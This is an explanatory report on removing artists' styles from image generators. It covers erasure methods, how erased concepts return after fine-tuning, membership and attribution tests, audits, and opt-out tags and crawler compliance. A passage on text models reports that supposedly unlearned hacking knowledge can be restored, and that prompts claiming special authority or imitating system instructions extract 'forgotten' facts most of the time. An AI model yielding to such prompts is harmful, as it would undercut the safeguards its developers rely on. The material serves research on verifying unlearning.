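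One test measured the damage to other objects by erasing five objects at once. With ordinary ESD, the erased objects were gone from 89% of the pictures, and the model still drew other objects recognisably 47% of the time. Adding more varied prompts alone raised the removal rate to 99%, but lowered the recognition rate for other objects to 35%.

### Keeping everything else intact

To limit such damage, most methods keep the edited model close to the original. MACE, like UCE, penalises changes to what it should preserve, and a setting controls the penalty's strength. Suriyakumar, Alur and colleagues (2024) suspected in *Unstable Unlearning* that small edits are also easy to undo by accident.

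Researchers used MACE to erase between 1 and 100 celebrities from Stable Diffusion, then fine-tuned the edited model on pictures of other celebrities, chosen at random. Some of the erased faces returned, including Jennifer Aniston's. The problem was worst when MACE had erased many people at once.

In further tests with ten celebrities, the results mostly supported their suspicion:

- **Stronger protection made the faces return more often.** Once the setting exceeded a fairly low value, software recognised the erased person in more than half of the pictures after fine-tuning.
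- **The replacement mattered.** Faces returned most when MACE had replaced each name with "a male celebrity" or "a female celebrity", and hardly at all when it had used "an object".
- **The new pictures mattered less.** Celebrities who were more similar to the erased ones did not bring back more faces than less similar ones. Fine-tuning on pictures of objects brought back fewer.

Erased objects also returned, but much less often. Suriyakumar and colleagues left out artists' styles because styles are hard to measure, so it is unclear how often one would come back this way. Companies update their models, and users fine-tune downloaded ones on their own pictures, so either could bring back an erased style without noticing.

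A company could make larger edits, but these can also affect output it wants to keep. In the few cases where Pham and colleagues couldn't recover an erased concept, the models could also produce poor images of unrelated things. The hardest method to get around was the strongest setting of Safe Latent Diffusion, which sometimes changed the entire content of a picture.

### Could the tests have taught the model the style?

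Textual inversion uses example pictures, so the invented word might have brought the style into a model that had really lost it. Pham and colleagues ran two controls to test this. In the first, they tried textual inversion on four film characters. Sonic and Miles Morales appear many times in Stable Diffusion's training data, Gwen Stacy appears rarely, and Spider-Man 2099 seems not to appear at all. Textual inversion worked much better for Sonic and Miles Morales. In the second, they trained two small models on handwritten digits, leaving all the zeros out of one model's training data. Textual inversion was worse at producing a zero with that model.

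These results make it unlikely that textual inversion can produce just anything from a few examples. But the evidence consists of sample pictures, and neither control involved an art style. A style is easier to put together from other people's work than a character's particular costume and face, which a model could hardly produce without training on them. A model trained without the illustrator's work could still draw ink hatching, harbours and dusk, and an invented word might combine them well enough to convince people.

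The closest thing to a control for styles is the experiment with Blank Canvas, the generator that Ren and colleagues trained almost without art. Textual inversion failed to produce Van Gogh's style in that model, which shows that the technique needs a model trained on more than photographs. But Blank Canvas lacked other painters' work as well as Van Gogh's, so the experiment can't show whether the technique would work on a model trained on every painter except him.

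The trace left by an artist's own work is really a difference:

$$\text{trace} = R(\text{edited model}) - R(\text{model that never saw the artist})$$

Here *R* is the resemblance measured by the same test in each model. For the edited models, *R* was 3.7. If a model trained without Van Gogh's paintings or copies of them scored 3.5, nearly all of the edited models' resemblance would be due to the example pictures and to other painters. If it scored 1.5, most of the resemblance would be left over from his own work. A comparison with the unedited model can't distinguish these cases, because that model learned from Van Gogh and from everyone else. Pham and colleagues did not test a model trained without his work, presumably because that would require training a large image generator again.

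The objection is much stronger when researchers fine-tune the edited model on examples. Liu and Zhang (2025), in *Erased or Dormant?*, used ESD to erase the styles of Picasso, Van Gogh, Rembrandt, Andy Warhol and Caravaggio, and then tried two kinds of brief further training. They scored how well the pictures matched a written description of each style:

| Model | Average score |
|---|---|
| Original | 0.219 |
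| After erasure | 0.093 |
| After training that reversed ESD's objective | 0.217 |
| After DreamBooth training on example pictures | 0.666 |

All five styles also returned after erasure with UCE. In a separate timing test with one erased object, both kinds of training took less than seven minutes on a single graphics card. Liu and Zhang conclude that the two erasure methods suppress a style without removing the model's ability to draw it.

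The DreamBooth result is weak evidence for that because its score is three times the original, so the examples must have added something. Blank Canvas also learned painters' styles from a few dozen works or fewer, so a style can appear after fine-tuning even in a model that never had it.

The return to 0.217 looks more convincing, because the reversed objective doesn't need an artist's pictures. However, Liu and Zhang's formula appears to take its training target from the original model, although they describe the signal as coming from the edited one. If the target did come from the original, the training may just have copied the style back. Their results still show that someone with the weights can restore a style quickly, which is what matters to an artist who wants the imitations to stop.

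The best evidence that something remains comes from tests that supply no examples of the target. Fuchi and Takagi used only text. Suriyakumar and colleagues used photographs of other people, but a model can't learn Jennifer Aniston's face from those, so her face must have survived in the weights. Styles may not behave the same way, because erasing a face depends mostly on a single layer of the model, while erasing a style depends on many.

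### The same problem in text models

Text models allow a cleaner test, because researchers can teach a model one set of facts and ask about another. 新智元's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘！46万神经元动几十个，黑客知识就复活* (2026), a Chinese news report, describes a 2024 experiment by Aghyad Deeb and Fabien Roger. They took models that had supposedly unlearned a set of facts, fine-tuned them on some of those facts, and asked about others that the models could not have inferred from the fine-tuning. Accuracy on those returned to 88% of its level before unlearning.

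There is no direct equivalent for a style. Ten of the illustrator's drawings share a style with the other 290, so a model fine-tuned on the ten would learn that style even if it had retained nothing from before.

In November 2026, Anthropic published research on text models trained to forget dangerous knowledge about hacking. Many of the models did badly on multiple-choice questions when they had to pick A, B, C or D. But for most of the questions they had known before, more than half of the models still gave the highest probability to the text of the right answer. Some of the methods seemed to block the answer just before the output, which resembles removing the link between an artist's name and a style that an image model can still draw.

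*Forgotten, or just hidden?* (Gupta, Surisetty et al., 2026), a Microsoft study with the University of Massachusetts Amherst, reached a similar conclusion by changing the questions. It tested six unlearning methods on TOFU, a benchmark of facts about invented authors. Four of the methods fine-tune the model. When given prompts designed to draw the facts out, those models leaked them in 72.8% to 84.3% of attempts, compared with 87.5% for a model that had unlearned nothing, according to a Taiwanese news report, *AI 遺忘機制破功 微軟研究揭對抗提示洩漏率逾七成* (何, 2026). The unlearning had therefore reduced leaks by about 3 to 15 percentage points.

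The wording of the prompt made a large difference. Prompts that claimed special authority or imitated system instructions succeeded 86.6% of the time on average, while multiple-choice questions succeeded 45% to 70% of the time. In seven languages other than English, only 33 of 1,116 attempts worked. Unlearning may carry over well to other languages, or the models may never have recalled these facts very well in them.

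TOFU uses invented authors, so a model could have learned about them only from the training data. Its results are therefore easier to interpret than those for styles, which a model can also learn from other artists' work.

### Methods that resist better

Newer methods try to erase a style across more prompt wordings without damaging the model's other outputs. Pham, Truong and colleagues propose an add-on called Diversified Unlearning. For methods such as ESD, it trains the model on pairs of prompts that share a context. "A fox in the style of Van Gogh" might be paired with the same fox in a neutral style, so that training changes the style but not the fox. Concept ablation used similar pairs for paintings in 2023, but the add-on works with several other methods.

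In the test with five objects, the add-on raised ESD's removal rate from 89% to 95% and the share of other objects that remained recognisable from 47% to 73%. It also helped AdvUnlearn, which trains against prompts chosen as likely to bring the concept back. AdvUnlearn alone removed the objects from every picture but kept only 46% of the others recognisable. With the add-on, it removed the objects from 99% of pictures and kept 73% of the others. AdvUnlearn is slow, however. Fuchi and Takagi left it out of their comparison because it would have taken more than five hours per concept.

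The add-on's effect on recovery was less consistent. After erasing ten celebrities, Pham, Truong and colleagues used random noise to try to bring the faces back, and an AI model rated the resemblance from 0 to 100:

| Method | Alone | With Diversified Unlearning |
|---|---|---|
| AP | 39.6 | 14.9 |
| AGE | 33.0 | 29.8 |
| UCE | 2.0 | 1.1 |

AP and AGE are two more recent methods that fine-tune the model. UCE appears to be almost immune to recovery, but it also did a lot of damage, scoring 31 on a similar scale for preserving other people, compared with 77 for ACE, the method that did well on the UnlearnCanvas styles. That damage may explain the apparent immunity, because a model that draws everyone badly will also draw the erased celebrities badly. The recovery tests covered celebrities, nudity and the video-game character Mario, so they don't show how well the add-on protects a style.

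Receler has the best score for styles among these results. When a prompt only implied the artist, it scored 0.42, more than twice ESD's 0.18, and it did little harm to other pictures. But that is still less than half of the 0.96 it scored when the prompt named the artist.

### Weights that show what was erased

An edit that removes an artist's style from a model can reveal whose style it was, even if nobody can bring the style back. *Your Unlearning Gives You Away* (Deng, Li and colleagues, October 2026) introduced TRACER, a method that compares the edited model's weights with the original's. It needs both sets of weights and a list of names to check, but it doesn't generate any pictures.

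TRACER looks for the names that best explain how the weights changed. For a single name and a single table of weights, leaving out several adjustments, the calculation is

$$\text{share explained} = \frac{\lVert \Delta W\, c \rVert^2}{\lVert c \rVert^2\, \lVert \Delta W \rVert^2}$$

where Δ*W* is the change in the weights and *c* is the encoded name. In the toy example, the weights went from 5 and 1 to 1 and 4, so the change was −4 and 3. The illustrator's name, (1, 0), explains 16/25 of it, or 64%. The word "art", (0, 1), explains 36%. The protected ink artist, (0.6, 0.8), explains none, because −4 × 0.6 + 3 × 0.8 = 0. Anyone with both versions of the table could tell that the illustrator was the likeliest target.

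When a company has erased several names, TRACER picks the best match, then repeatedly looks for the name that explains most of what remains. It estimates how many names were erased from the point where the next candidate no longer stands out.

Deng and colleagues tested TRACER on artists' styles with 14 erasure methods and three image generators, erasing up to 20 styles at once. They counted a result as correct only if TRACER found every erased style and no others. It was correct every time except when ESD had erased ten styles together, where it was correct for 92% of the edited models. It was always correct for AdvUnlearn and two other methods designed to resist recovery.

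Comparing pictures from before and after the edit works much less well than TRACER, because erasing one thing also weakens similar things. In a test with five objects erased by UCE, TRACER found all of them, while comparing pictures found only 37%, even when the researchers specified the number of erased objects.

This kind of trace shows that someone edited the model to suppress a particular name, which a company may have promised to keep confidential. It doesn't mean that the model can still draw the style. TRACER wouldn't work on a service that keeps its weights private. But if a company publishes an edited version of an open model, anyone with a list of artists could find out who had asked for removal. Deng and colleagues warn that this would also show attackers which styles to try to bring back.

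## How can an artist check whether work was used, and whether it is gone?

An illustrator who suspects that a company trained on the 300 drawings may want to know whether they were in the training set, whether a given generated picture depends on them, and whether the company removed them as promised. Each question needs its own evidence, because a drawing can be in the training set and hardly affect any picture, and a model can learn the illustrator's style from other people's copies.

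### Searching the training set

The most direct check is to search the training data for the work. Outsiders can do this for early versions of Stable Diffusion because their training pictures came from LAION, a public collection of web addresses and captions. If the address of the drawing of fishing boats is on the list, the company very probably trained on that drawing, though developers often filter such lists before training.

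Finding nothing is weaker evidence than finding a match, because a search for the illustrator's name misses reposts whose captions leave it out. Searching by image finds more of them. But many companies keep their training sets private, in which case an outsider can only test the model.

### Membership inference

Membership inference tests whether a model was trained on a particular work. A diffusion model should predict the noise added to a picture slightly better if it trained on that picture than if it trained only on similar ones. The simplest test adds noise to the work and measures the model's error in predicting it. A moderate amount of noise works best, because with very little or a lot, the task is about equally difficult whether or not the model trained on the picture.

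In large models the difference is tiny. Dubiński, Kowalczuk and colleagues (2024), in *CDI*, tried four such tests on eight diffusion models, allowing each test to wrongly flag 1% of the pictures a model had not trained on. On average, the tests caught between 1.0% and 2.2% of the pictures it had trained on, little better than guessing.

Earlier results for membership inference tests looked much better because the evaluations were easier. According to *Towards More Realistic Membership Inference Attacks on Large Diffusion Models* (2024), the tests do very well on a model fine-tuned on a small set of Pokémon pictures, but much worse on a fair set of Stable Diffusion's original training data. Liang and You (2024), in *Real-World Benchmarks Make Membership Inference Attacks Fail on Diffusion Models*, also found that earlier evaluations were too optimistic. The Pokémon result suggests that the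 tests could help an illustrator who suspects someone of training a LoRA on their drawings.

A newer test needs only the pictures a model generates. In *Black-box Membership Inference Attacks on the Pre-training Data of Image-generation Models*, Qi, Wang and colleagues (2026) have a language model rewrite a picture's caption in many ways, some close to the original and others with changed details. They generate pictures from each version and measure how closely the best results resemble the picture being tested. If the model trained on that picture, slightly different captions should still produce something like it. Otherwise, the results should vary more. The test still works with a caption written by software, though a little less well.

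With false alarms limited to 5%, the test caught 14% to 18% of the training pictures in four versions of Stable Diffusion. Suppose it catches 16%, and the company trained on 100 of the illustrator's 300 drawings. The test would flag about 16 of those 100 and about 10 of the other 200, so more than a third of the flagged drawings would be false alarms. It would also miss about 84 of the drawings the company used.

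Qi and colleagues report that the test also works on DALL-E 3, Gemini 2.0 and GPT-4o, whose training data are secret. For these models they compared pictures from LAION with Flickr pictures released after January 1, 2025. But they could only presume that the companies had trained on the LAION pictures, so this result is less certain.

### Testing a whole portfolio

Weak evidence about single drawings can add up. If the company used all 300, the same test would flag about 48 of them, compared with about 15 if it used none. That gap is too large to put down to chance, provided the 5% false-alarm rate holds for this illustrator's work. Qi and colleagues found that a set of 30 pictures from the training data scored higher than a set of 30 from outside it more than 95% of the time. But comparing two sets is easier than the illustrator's task, which is to decide whether a single portfolio's score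 is suspiciously high.

Dubiński and colleagues designed their method, CDI, for that decision:

1. The artist supplies published works and an equal number of comparable unpublished ones, such as sketches.
2. A neutral arbiter runs several membership tests on all of them.
3. A simple scoring program learns from some of the works which combination of results best separates published from unpublished.
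4. The arbiter scores the remaining works and checks whether the published ones score significantly higher. The threshold is a result that would occur by chance less than 1% of the time.

The test needed 70 published works for one model and 200 for another, both trained on 80,000 captioned photographs. It needed between 1,000 and 6,000 for five models trained on about 1.28 million images. The illustrator's 300 drawings would therefore have been enough for the first two models but not for the other five, and commercial training sets are far larger. The arbiter also needs the model's noise predictions or weights, which a company would have to provide.

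Few artists have thousands of unpublished works, so *Dataset Usage Inference without Shadow Models or Held-out Data* (Łapacz, Pawlak and colleagues, 2026) replaces them with new versions of the published works, made by a different type of image generator. It also runs the originals through part of that generator so that both groups have the same technical flaws. It then estimates what share of the portfolio the company used.

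For portfolios of 1,000 images, the estimates were off by an average of 6 to 13 percentage points in four autoregressive models. In the one diffusion model tested, the average error was 22 to 28 points, so if the company had used half the portfolio, an estimate of 25% or 75% would be normal. With 100 images, the error in the diffusion model ranged from 22 to 48 points, depending on the statistical method. The tests left out the case where the company had used none of the portfolio, so the results don't show how well the method could confirm a complete removal.

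### Why a positive result is not proof

CDI tests a collection of images, not specific ones. For that reason alone, the claim that it "can prove whether specific images were employed" is too strong. CISPA, the German research centre where some of CDI's developers work, made the claim in a 2025 press release.

Zhang, Das and colleagues (2024) raise a deeper objection in *Membership Inference Attacks Cannot Prove that a Model Was Trained On Your Data*. The illustrator must show that the test would rarely give a positive result for a company that had not used the drawings. That requires knowing how the company's model would have behaved without them, and finding out would mean training the model again.

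Unpublished sketches don't solve this problem. They may be less finished than the published drawings, and a model could respond to that difference. More importantly, publishing a drawing changes what other people put online. In an example from Zhang and colleagues, a model trained on no part of the Harry Potter books would still assign a higher probability to the name "Harry Potter" than to a name J.K. Rowling had considered and rejected, because so many websites discuss the books. Similarly, if former students have copied the published fishing boats, a model trained on their copies may handle the original better than a sketch nobody has seen.

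Dubiński and colleagues tested images that the models had not trained on and found no false alarms. But those images came from ready-made collections divided into training and test sets, so the test didn't reproduce the effects of publication. A positive result gives the illustrator good reason to ask for the training records, but it cannot replace them.

Zhang and colleagues recommend three kinds of evidence instead. The first is a random code that the owner adds before publishing. They use the example of a string of characters hidden in a news article, and an illustrator could adapt this by adding a code to the captions. Suppose the illustrator picks one of 1,000 possible codes at random and later ranks all 1,000 by how well the model handles them. If the model never trained on the code, then

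$$P(\text{real code ranks in the top } k) \;\le\; \frac{k}{1000}$$

A place in the top ten would therefore happen by luck at most 1% of the time. The calculation works because the illustrator chose at random and the code means nothing to anyone else. The test would detect nothing if the company replaced the captions with its own.

The second is a watermark, a hidden pattern in the works that leaves a detectable signal in a model trained on them. Overlapping claims may complicate this, since a poster shop could add its own watermark to the fishing boats. *DWBench* (2026) therefore includes tests with several watermarks and owners. Neither method helps with drawings that companies have already collected. The third is a near-copy in the model's output. It needs no preparation and is very unlikely to be a coincidence, but models memorise few drawings well enough to produce one.

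### Which works does a picture depend on?

Even with the complete training set, an illustrator would not know which works affected a particular picture. Wang and colleagues estimate this with attribution by unlearning. Removing each training picture in turn would take far too long, so they unlearn the generated picture instead:

1. They treat the generated picture as if it had been in the training set, and adjust the weights so that the model predicts its noise less well. A penalty protects the weights that matter most for the real training data.
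2. They measure how much the model's error has risen on every training picture.
3. They rank the training pictures by that increase.

If making a model unlearn a harbour picture it generated leaves it much worse at reproducing a training picture of fishing boats, but no worse at reproducing a photograph of a dog, the fishing boat picture probably helped to produce the harbour. Wang and colleagues tested this on styles using models fine-tuned on known examples, including ten models of artists' styles. Their method found the artists' examples among 100,000 other pictures much more reliably than software that looks for resemblance, which sometimes matched pictures by subject instead of style.

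Sony AI published a revised version in May 2026. Serrà, Goswami and colleagues (2026), in *Training Data Attribution in Diffusion Models via Mirrored Unlearning and Noise-Consistent Skew*, continue ordinary training while they unlearn the generated picture, and stop once the model handles it almost as badly as an untrained model would. They then score each training picture by the relative change in its error:

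$$\text{score} = \text{average of } \frac{E_{\text{after}} - E_{\text{before}}}{E_{\text{after}} + E_{\text{before}}}$$

An increase from 0.1 to 0.2 scores 0.33, while one from 0.5 to 0.6 scores only 0.09. The method also uses the same random noise before and after unlearning. Without this, it did 19% worse, because differences in the noise can hide the effect of unlearning.

To evaluate a method, they generated 20 pictures and removed the 2% of training images that the method ranked highest for each picture, up to 40% of the set in all. They retrained the model from scratch, generated the 20 pictures again from the same starting noise, and compared the changes with those after removing random images. A score of 1 means that removing the chosen images always changed the pictures more than removing random ones, and 0.5 means that the method did no better than random choice.

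| Training images | Sony's method | Best other method | Wang and colleagues' method |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small photographs (CIFAR10) | 0.90 | 0.79 | 0.55 |
| Artworks (ArtBench10) | 0.84 | 0.76 | 0.51 |
| Captioned photographs (COCO) | 0.76 | 0.72 | 0.53 |

The last column is surprising because Wang and colleagues had found their own method among the best in a similar test. Serrà and colleagues suggest that the method's settings are hard to choose. They also compared the training images that different methods ranked highest, and almost no two methods had more than 35% of them in common. Two experts using different software could therefore name mostly different drawings as the sources of the same picture.

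These methods also always produce a ranking, even when no single work mattered much, so the illustrator's drawing could come first and still have had very little effect. Removing 40% of the training images at random left the generated pictures strikingly similar, which fits the attribution decay described earlier. The test images were at most 64 pixels wide. An outsider would also need the model's weights and the full training set to run the method.

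### Which artist did the prompt name?

It may be easier to find out whether a user asked for the illustrator by name. Some art-sharing sites prohibit pictures made by prompting with an artist's name, but their moderators rarely see the prompt. Su and colleagues built a benchmark to test whether software could identify the named artist from the picture alone. It contains 1.95 million pictures generated by Stable Diffusion 1.5, Stable Diffusion XL, PixArt-Σ and Midjourney.

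No method was right more than 91% of the time. Long prompts made the task harder, and prompts that named several artists were the hardest. Software trained on generated pictures did best with familiar artists and long prompts, while software trained on real artworks often did better when the style was obvious. Training on pictures from more generators didn't improve results for a generator missing from the training data.

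It was also difficult to detect whether a prompt named any artist at all. The best method was right 92.5% of the time with short prompts but only 70.7% with long ones, compared with 50% for guessing. A site that relied on this method would wrongly accuse many users.

A correct identification shows what a user typed, which may matter to a moderator, but not that the company trained on the illustrator's own files. Software can also miss deliberate imitation if the user described the style or used a LoRA. Su and colleagues did not test pictures from models fine-tuned on an artist's work.

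### Has the removal happened?

A company that says it has removed the drawings will probably offer pictures from before and after as evidence. There are three common ways to compare them, and each can mislead:

- **Style classifiers** choose from the styles they know, and a lesser-known illustrator may not be among them. They can also count a ruined picture as a successful removal, as the UnlearnCanvas results showed.
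- **Similarity scores** mix style with subject and depend on the prompt. In Su and colleagues' tests of Stable Diffusion XL, the average similarity between generated pictures and the named artist's real work was 0.57 for short prompts and 0.48 for long ones. A company could report a drop of that size just by using longer prompts after the supposed removal.
- **Human ratings** capture what matters to most artists, but people can judge only the pictures they see. If the company shows them only pictures made with the artist's name, they will miss a style that other prompts can still bring back.

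A filter could also change the pictures without changing the model. If the company blocks the illustrator's name, for example, every picture made with that name will pass the check. *Rethinking the Verification of Machine Unlearning* (2026) makes the general point that outputs come from the company being audited, so they need not reflect what happened inside the model.

Checking inside a model requires access to its weights. *No Concept Escapes the Audit* (Deng, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes tests that bypass the prompt and still find erased concepts. The paper also presents an erasure method that uses such tests during training. Attempts to recover a concept erased this way succeed about a fifth as often as with the best earlier method. If companies adopt this approach, auditors will need tests that companies have not trained their models to pass.

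Comparing the weights or behaviour of the old and new models can provide more evidence. However, *Auditable Unlearning for LLMs* (2026), a study of language models, warns that a signal useful to an auditor can also reveal whose data was in the training set. It proposes letting auditors see the signal inside the model while hiding it from ordinary users.

The checks differ a good deal in what an artist would need:

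| Check | What it needs | What it can show |
|---|---|---|
| Dataset search | The training list, and ideally the images | Whether a file or its copies were on the list |
| Membership test from outputs | Access to the generator, and a caption | Weak evidence about one work, stronger evidence about many |
| CDI | Noise predictions or weights, and unpublished works | Whether the company probably used part of a portfolio |
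| Random code | A code added before publication, and a way to rank the alternatives | Use of the marked data, with a known false-alarm rate |
| Attribution by unlearning | Weights and the full training set | Which works probably affected a picture most |
| Identifying the prompted artist | The picture, and examples from the same generator | Whether the user probably typed the artist's name |
| Classifiers, similarity scores and ratings | Generated pictures | Whether the tested prompts still produce the style |
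| Audit of a removal | Training records, weights and access to the live service | Whether the company did what it said |

### What would convince an outside artist?

The company is unlikely to give every artist its weights and training data. *Towards Reliable Forgetting* (2025), a survey of verification methods, describes a possible solution in which an independent auditor checks the company's work on behalf of the data's owner. To convince the illustrator, the auditor would need at least the following:

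- **An exact claim.** The company should say whether it retrained the model, edited its weights or added a filter, and which versions of the model are affected.
- **A list of what it removed.** This should include the reposts and near-copies that an image search found, with enough detail for the auditor to repeat the search.
- **Records of the new training run.** The company could give the auditor digital fingerprints of the training set and the saved weights as it trains, so that it can't quietly change them later. The auditor could then search the training set for the drawings and repeat parts of the run to see whether the records are genuine.
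- **The origin of every component.** If the company started from older weights that had already learned from the drawings, or kept a text encoder trained on them, it has not removed their influence.
- **A check of the live service.** The auditor must confirm that customers are using the new model.
- **Tests that the company did not choose.** These should include the illustrator's name, misspellings, descriptions of the style and many different starting noises. The auditor should compare the results with a model that never trained on the drawings, if one exists.

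For a retrained model, the records are the most important evidence. Tests can expose a mistake, such as a batch of missed reposts, but good results alone cannot prove that the drawings are gone. Even if a membership test flagged 48 of the 300 drawings before the removal and only 15 afterwards, the company might still have kept a few.

If the company edited the old model instead, the auditor could confirm from the records that the model had been trained on the drawings. The auditor's only evidence of removal would be that certain attempts to produce the style had failed. Neither kind of audit can cover old weights that other people have already downloaded.

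## What have artists tried, and did it work?

Artists have asked companies to remove their work, marked it as off limits for training, altered the images they publish, and used lists that block their names as prompts. Some of these steps can make imitation harder in future models or on a particular website. None removes anything from a copy of a model that someone has already downloaded. The best-known case is the painter Greg Rutkowski, whose name stopped working as a prompt in a new version of Stable Diffusion until a LoRA, a small add-on to the model, made it possible to imitate his style again.

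### Greg Rutkowski and Stable Diffusion

Rutkowski is a Polish digital artist who paints fantasy scenes, including illustrations for *Dungeons & Dragons* and *Magic: The Gathering*. Stability AI released Stable Diffusion in August 2022, and by mid-September people had used Rutkowski's name in about 93,000 prompts, according to MIT Technology Review's *This artist is dominating AI-generated art. And he's not happy about it* (2022). The figure came from Lexica, a website that tracked more than 10 million generated images and their prompts. Michelangelo, Picasso and Leonardo da Vinci each appeared in about 2,000 prompts or fewer.

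Many of his paintings were on ArtStation, a website where professional artists show their portfolios. He had added descriptions in English, which help people with visual impairments and make pictures easier to find in search engines. The descriptions also gave the model good captions to learn from. An earlier image generator had listed his name as an example prompt.

Rutkowski first thought the attention might bring him a new audience. Then he searched for his own name and found pictures he hadn't made. "It's been just a month. What about in a year?" he told MIT Technology Review. He worried that AI images would make his own work impossible to find, but he didn't blame the people who typed his name into prompts.

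He and other artists asked Stability AI to remove their work, according to Harrison Dupré in *Guy Puts Artist Back Into AI System*. Carolyn Henderson made the same request for her husband, the painter Steve Henderson, and said the company "neither acknowledged nor answered" it. Stability AI's chief technology officer advised artists to contact LAION, the nonprofit that had compiled the training data. But LAION could only remove pictures from its list, which would not change a model that Stability AI had already trained.

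In November 2022, Stability AI released Stable Diffusion 2, and users soon noticed that prompts with Greg Rutkowski's name no longer produced pictures much like his. The Verge's *Stable Diffusion made copying artists and generating porn harder* (2022) quotes one user's comment, "What did you do to greg."

### Did Stability AI remove his paintings?

Many users assumed that Stability AI had filtered artists out of Stable Diffusion 2. Emad Mostaque, the company's founder, denied this at the time, telling The Verge that "there has been no specific filtering of artists here". In The Decoder's *Stable Diffusion v2 removes NSFW images and causes protests*, he explained that the company had replaced the text encoder. The first versions used CLIP, which OpenAI had trained on private data with "loads of celebrities and artists". Version 2 used OpenCLIP, trained on LAION's data, which had fewer of them.

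The choice of text encoder can weaken the effect of an artist's name in a prompt, even if every painting stays in the training set. Stability AI did not train the text encoder along with the rest of the model, so the image model had to use the numbers the encoder produced. If an encoder gives "Greg Rutkowski" nearly the same numbers as many other names, the image model can't easily connect his name with his paintings.

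The Algorithmic Bridge's *Stable Diffusion 2 Is Not What Users Expected* also says that the works stayed in the data, but it says that Stability AI removed the names of famous modern artists from the captions. Mostaque's version fits the other evidence better. Stability AI's description, published with version 2.1, confirms the new encoder and mentions no filter except one for adult content. Verma and colleagues also found that version 2.1 could still imitate modern artists by name if the training data contained enough of their works, which would be odd if the company had deleted those names.

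The model most likely trained on Rutkowski's work again but responded less to his name. The adult-content filter was strict and may have caught some paintings by mistake. Mostaque didn't answer when The Verge asked whether the company had made the changes to avoid legal trouble, but even a legal motive would not mean that the paintings had been removed from the training data.

### The LoRA

In 2023, a user called Lykon trained a LoRA on Rutkowski's style and posted it on CivitAI. Lykon explained that Rutkowski's name had been among the most used in prompts for version 1.5 and "now it's mostly gone". Lykon offered to delete the LoRA if Rutkowski asked, but Harrison Dupré points out that Rutkowski couldn't stop other people from making similar ones.

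The LoRA was trained on new examples, so its success doesn't show that Stable Diffusion 2 had retained his style. Ren and colleagues' results suggest that the LoRA would have worked even if Stability AI had removed all his paintings from the training data. People could also skip the LoRA and keep using version 1.5, where prompting with his name still worked.

### Registries and tags

Rutkowski had no way to opt out before Stability AI trained its model. Since then, several organisations have created ways for artists to tell developers not to use their work.

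Opt-outs are possible partly because of how developers collect pictures. Spawning's *Opt-outs that Work in the World of AI Data Scraping* explains that a developer usually starts with an existing list of links, such as LAION's, and then downloads the picture at each link. The developer can check for objections just before downloading, even if the list is several years old.

The artists Holly Herndon and Mat Dryhurst launched Have I Been Trained, a website that lets people search LAION's list of more than 5 billion images. Spawning's *One Size Does Not Fit All* describes how artists who find their work there can add it to the Do Not Train Registry. Artists can also use the search to look for reposts of their work. According to the profile *Spawning Do Not Train Registry*, the registry covers future training datasets and works as a "preference signal". It helps only if developers consult it,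 and it cannot change a model they have already trained.

In November 2022, the online art community DeviantArt introduced two tags, "noai" and "noimageai", which a website can put in a page's code or send with an image file. Meyer (2022), in *Stable Diffusion's push to develop A.I. 'art' technology*, reports that the site first required artists to request the tags but dropped this requirement the same day after protests. DeviantArt's *UPDATE All Deviations Are Opted Out of AI Datasets* says that anyone who trains a model on material from the site must leave out tagged works under its terms of service. *Creatives Fight Back* noted at the time that it was less clear what would happen to a developer who ignored the tags.

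Few other websites adopted the tags. *Somesite I Used To Crawl* (Liu, Luo and colleagues, 2024) found that in October 2024, 17 of the 10,000 most popular sites used "noai" and 16 used "noimageai".

ArtStation, which had hosted many of Rutkowski's paintings, also offered a NoAI tag in 2022 but left it off by default. An artist who did nothing had neither allowed nor forbidden training. ArtStation said in *NoAI Tagging on Projects* (2022) that it didn't want to become a gatekeeper whose terms "stifle AI research and commercialization".

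In September 2026, a month after KitBash bought the site, ArtStation reversed its policy and turned the tag on for every new project and added it to all the old ones, according to 80 Level's *ArtStation Will Block AI Crawlers From Scraping Artists' Work*. It also began working with Cloudflare, a company that handles web traffic for other sites, to block known AI crawlers (programs that visit websites and download what they find). ArtStation admitted that nothing can make public artwork impossible to collect.

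Plunkett (2026) writes in *ArtStation Has New Owners* that artists' reactions mostly fell between "finally" and "fine, but it's too late". Both reactions are fair. The new default protects paintings that artists upload from now on and may keep older ones out of new collections, but it does nothing about the copies that developers have already downloaded.

### Why defaults matter

The oldest and most common way to turn crawlers away is robots.txt, a file in which a website's owner lists unwanted crawlers and the pages they should avoid. Liu and colleagues surveyed 203 artists and found that 59% had never heard of it. After reading a short explanation, 75% of that group said they would probably use it.

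Far fewer artists do so in practice. The researchers examined the personal websites of 1,182 artists, most of whom used a hosting company. What the artists did depended heavily on what their host made easy:

| Host | How an artist could turn away AI crawlers | Share of artists' sites that did |
|---|---|---|
| Carbonmade | The host did it for everyone | 100% |
| Squarespace | By pressing one button | 17% |
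| Wix (paid version) | By editing robots.txt | 0% |
| ArtStation | No option in robots.txt | 0% |

ArtStation already used a test to screen automated visitors at that time, so its pages weren't entirely open. But about a fifth of the artists in the sample had their websites there, and its decision in 2026 covered all of its users. A button that each artist had to find would probably have covered only a minority of them. Other companies have also started to act for their users. 404 Media reports that Patreon, where people pay creators through subscriptions, is working with Cloudflare to block known training crawlers across its whole site.

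### Do developers obey?

Crawlers can ignore robots.txt, and most of the artists who were new to it doubted that AI companies would follow it. Liu and colleagues tested this by setting up two small websites and monitoring them from September 2024 to March 2025. The robots.txt file on one site disallowed all crawlers, while the file on the other named each AI crawler separately.

In one test, seven of the nine AI crawlers that visited obeyed robots.txt, the file that tells crawlers which parts of a website they may access. The seven included the crawlers that collect training data for OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta, and the one from Common Crawl, a public archive that many developers use. The crawler of ByteDance, the company behind TikTok, downloaded the file but ignored it. The ninth crawler, which fetches pages when a ChatGPT user asks for them, visited once without checking the file, although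 it obeyed the file in a separate test.

Smaller services did much worse. The researchers also tested 23 crawlers that other companies run for apps inside ChatGPT, and only one consistently read and obeyed the file, while 20 never read it. These crawlers fetch pages to answer a user's question, so they matter less for training, but a company could later train on the conversations.

For large developers, the results are better than many artists expected, but the test shows only what crawlers download directly from a site whose owner objects. A company that respects the illustrator's robots.txt could still collect the fishing boat illustrations from a poster shop's website or from a dataset that someone else compiled years ago. The test also ended in March 2025, and companies can change their crawlers at any time.

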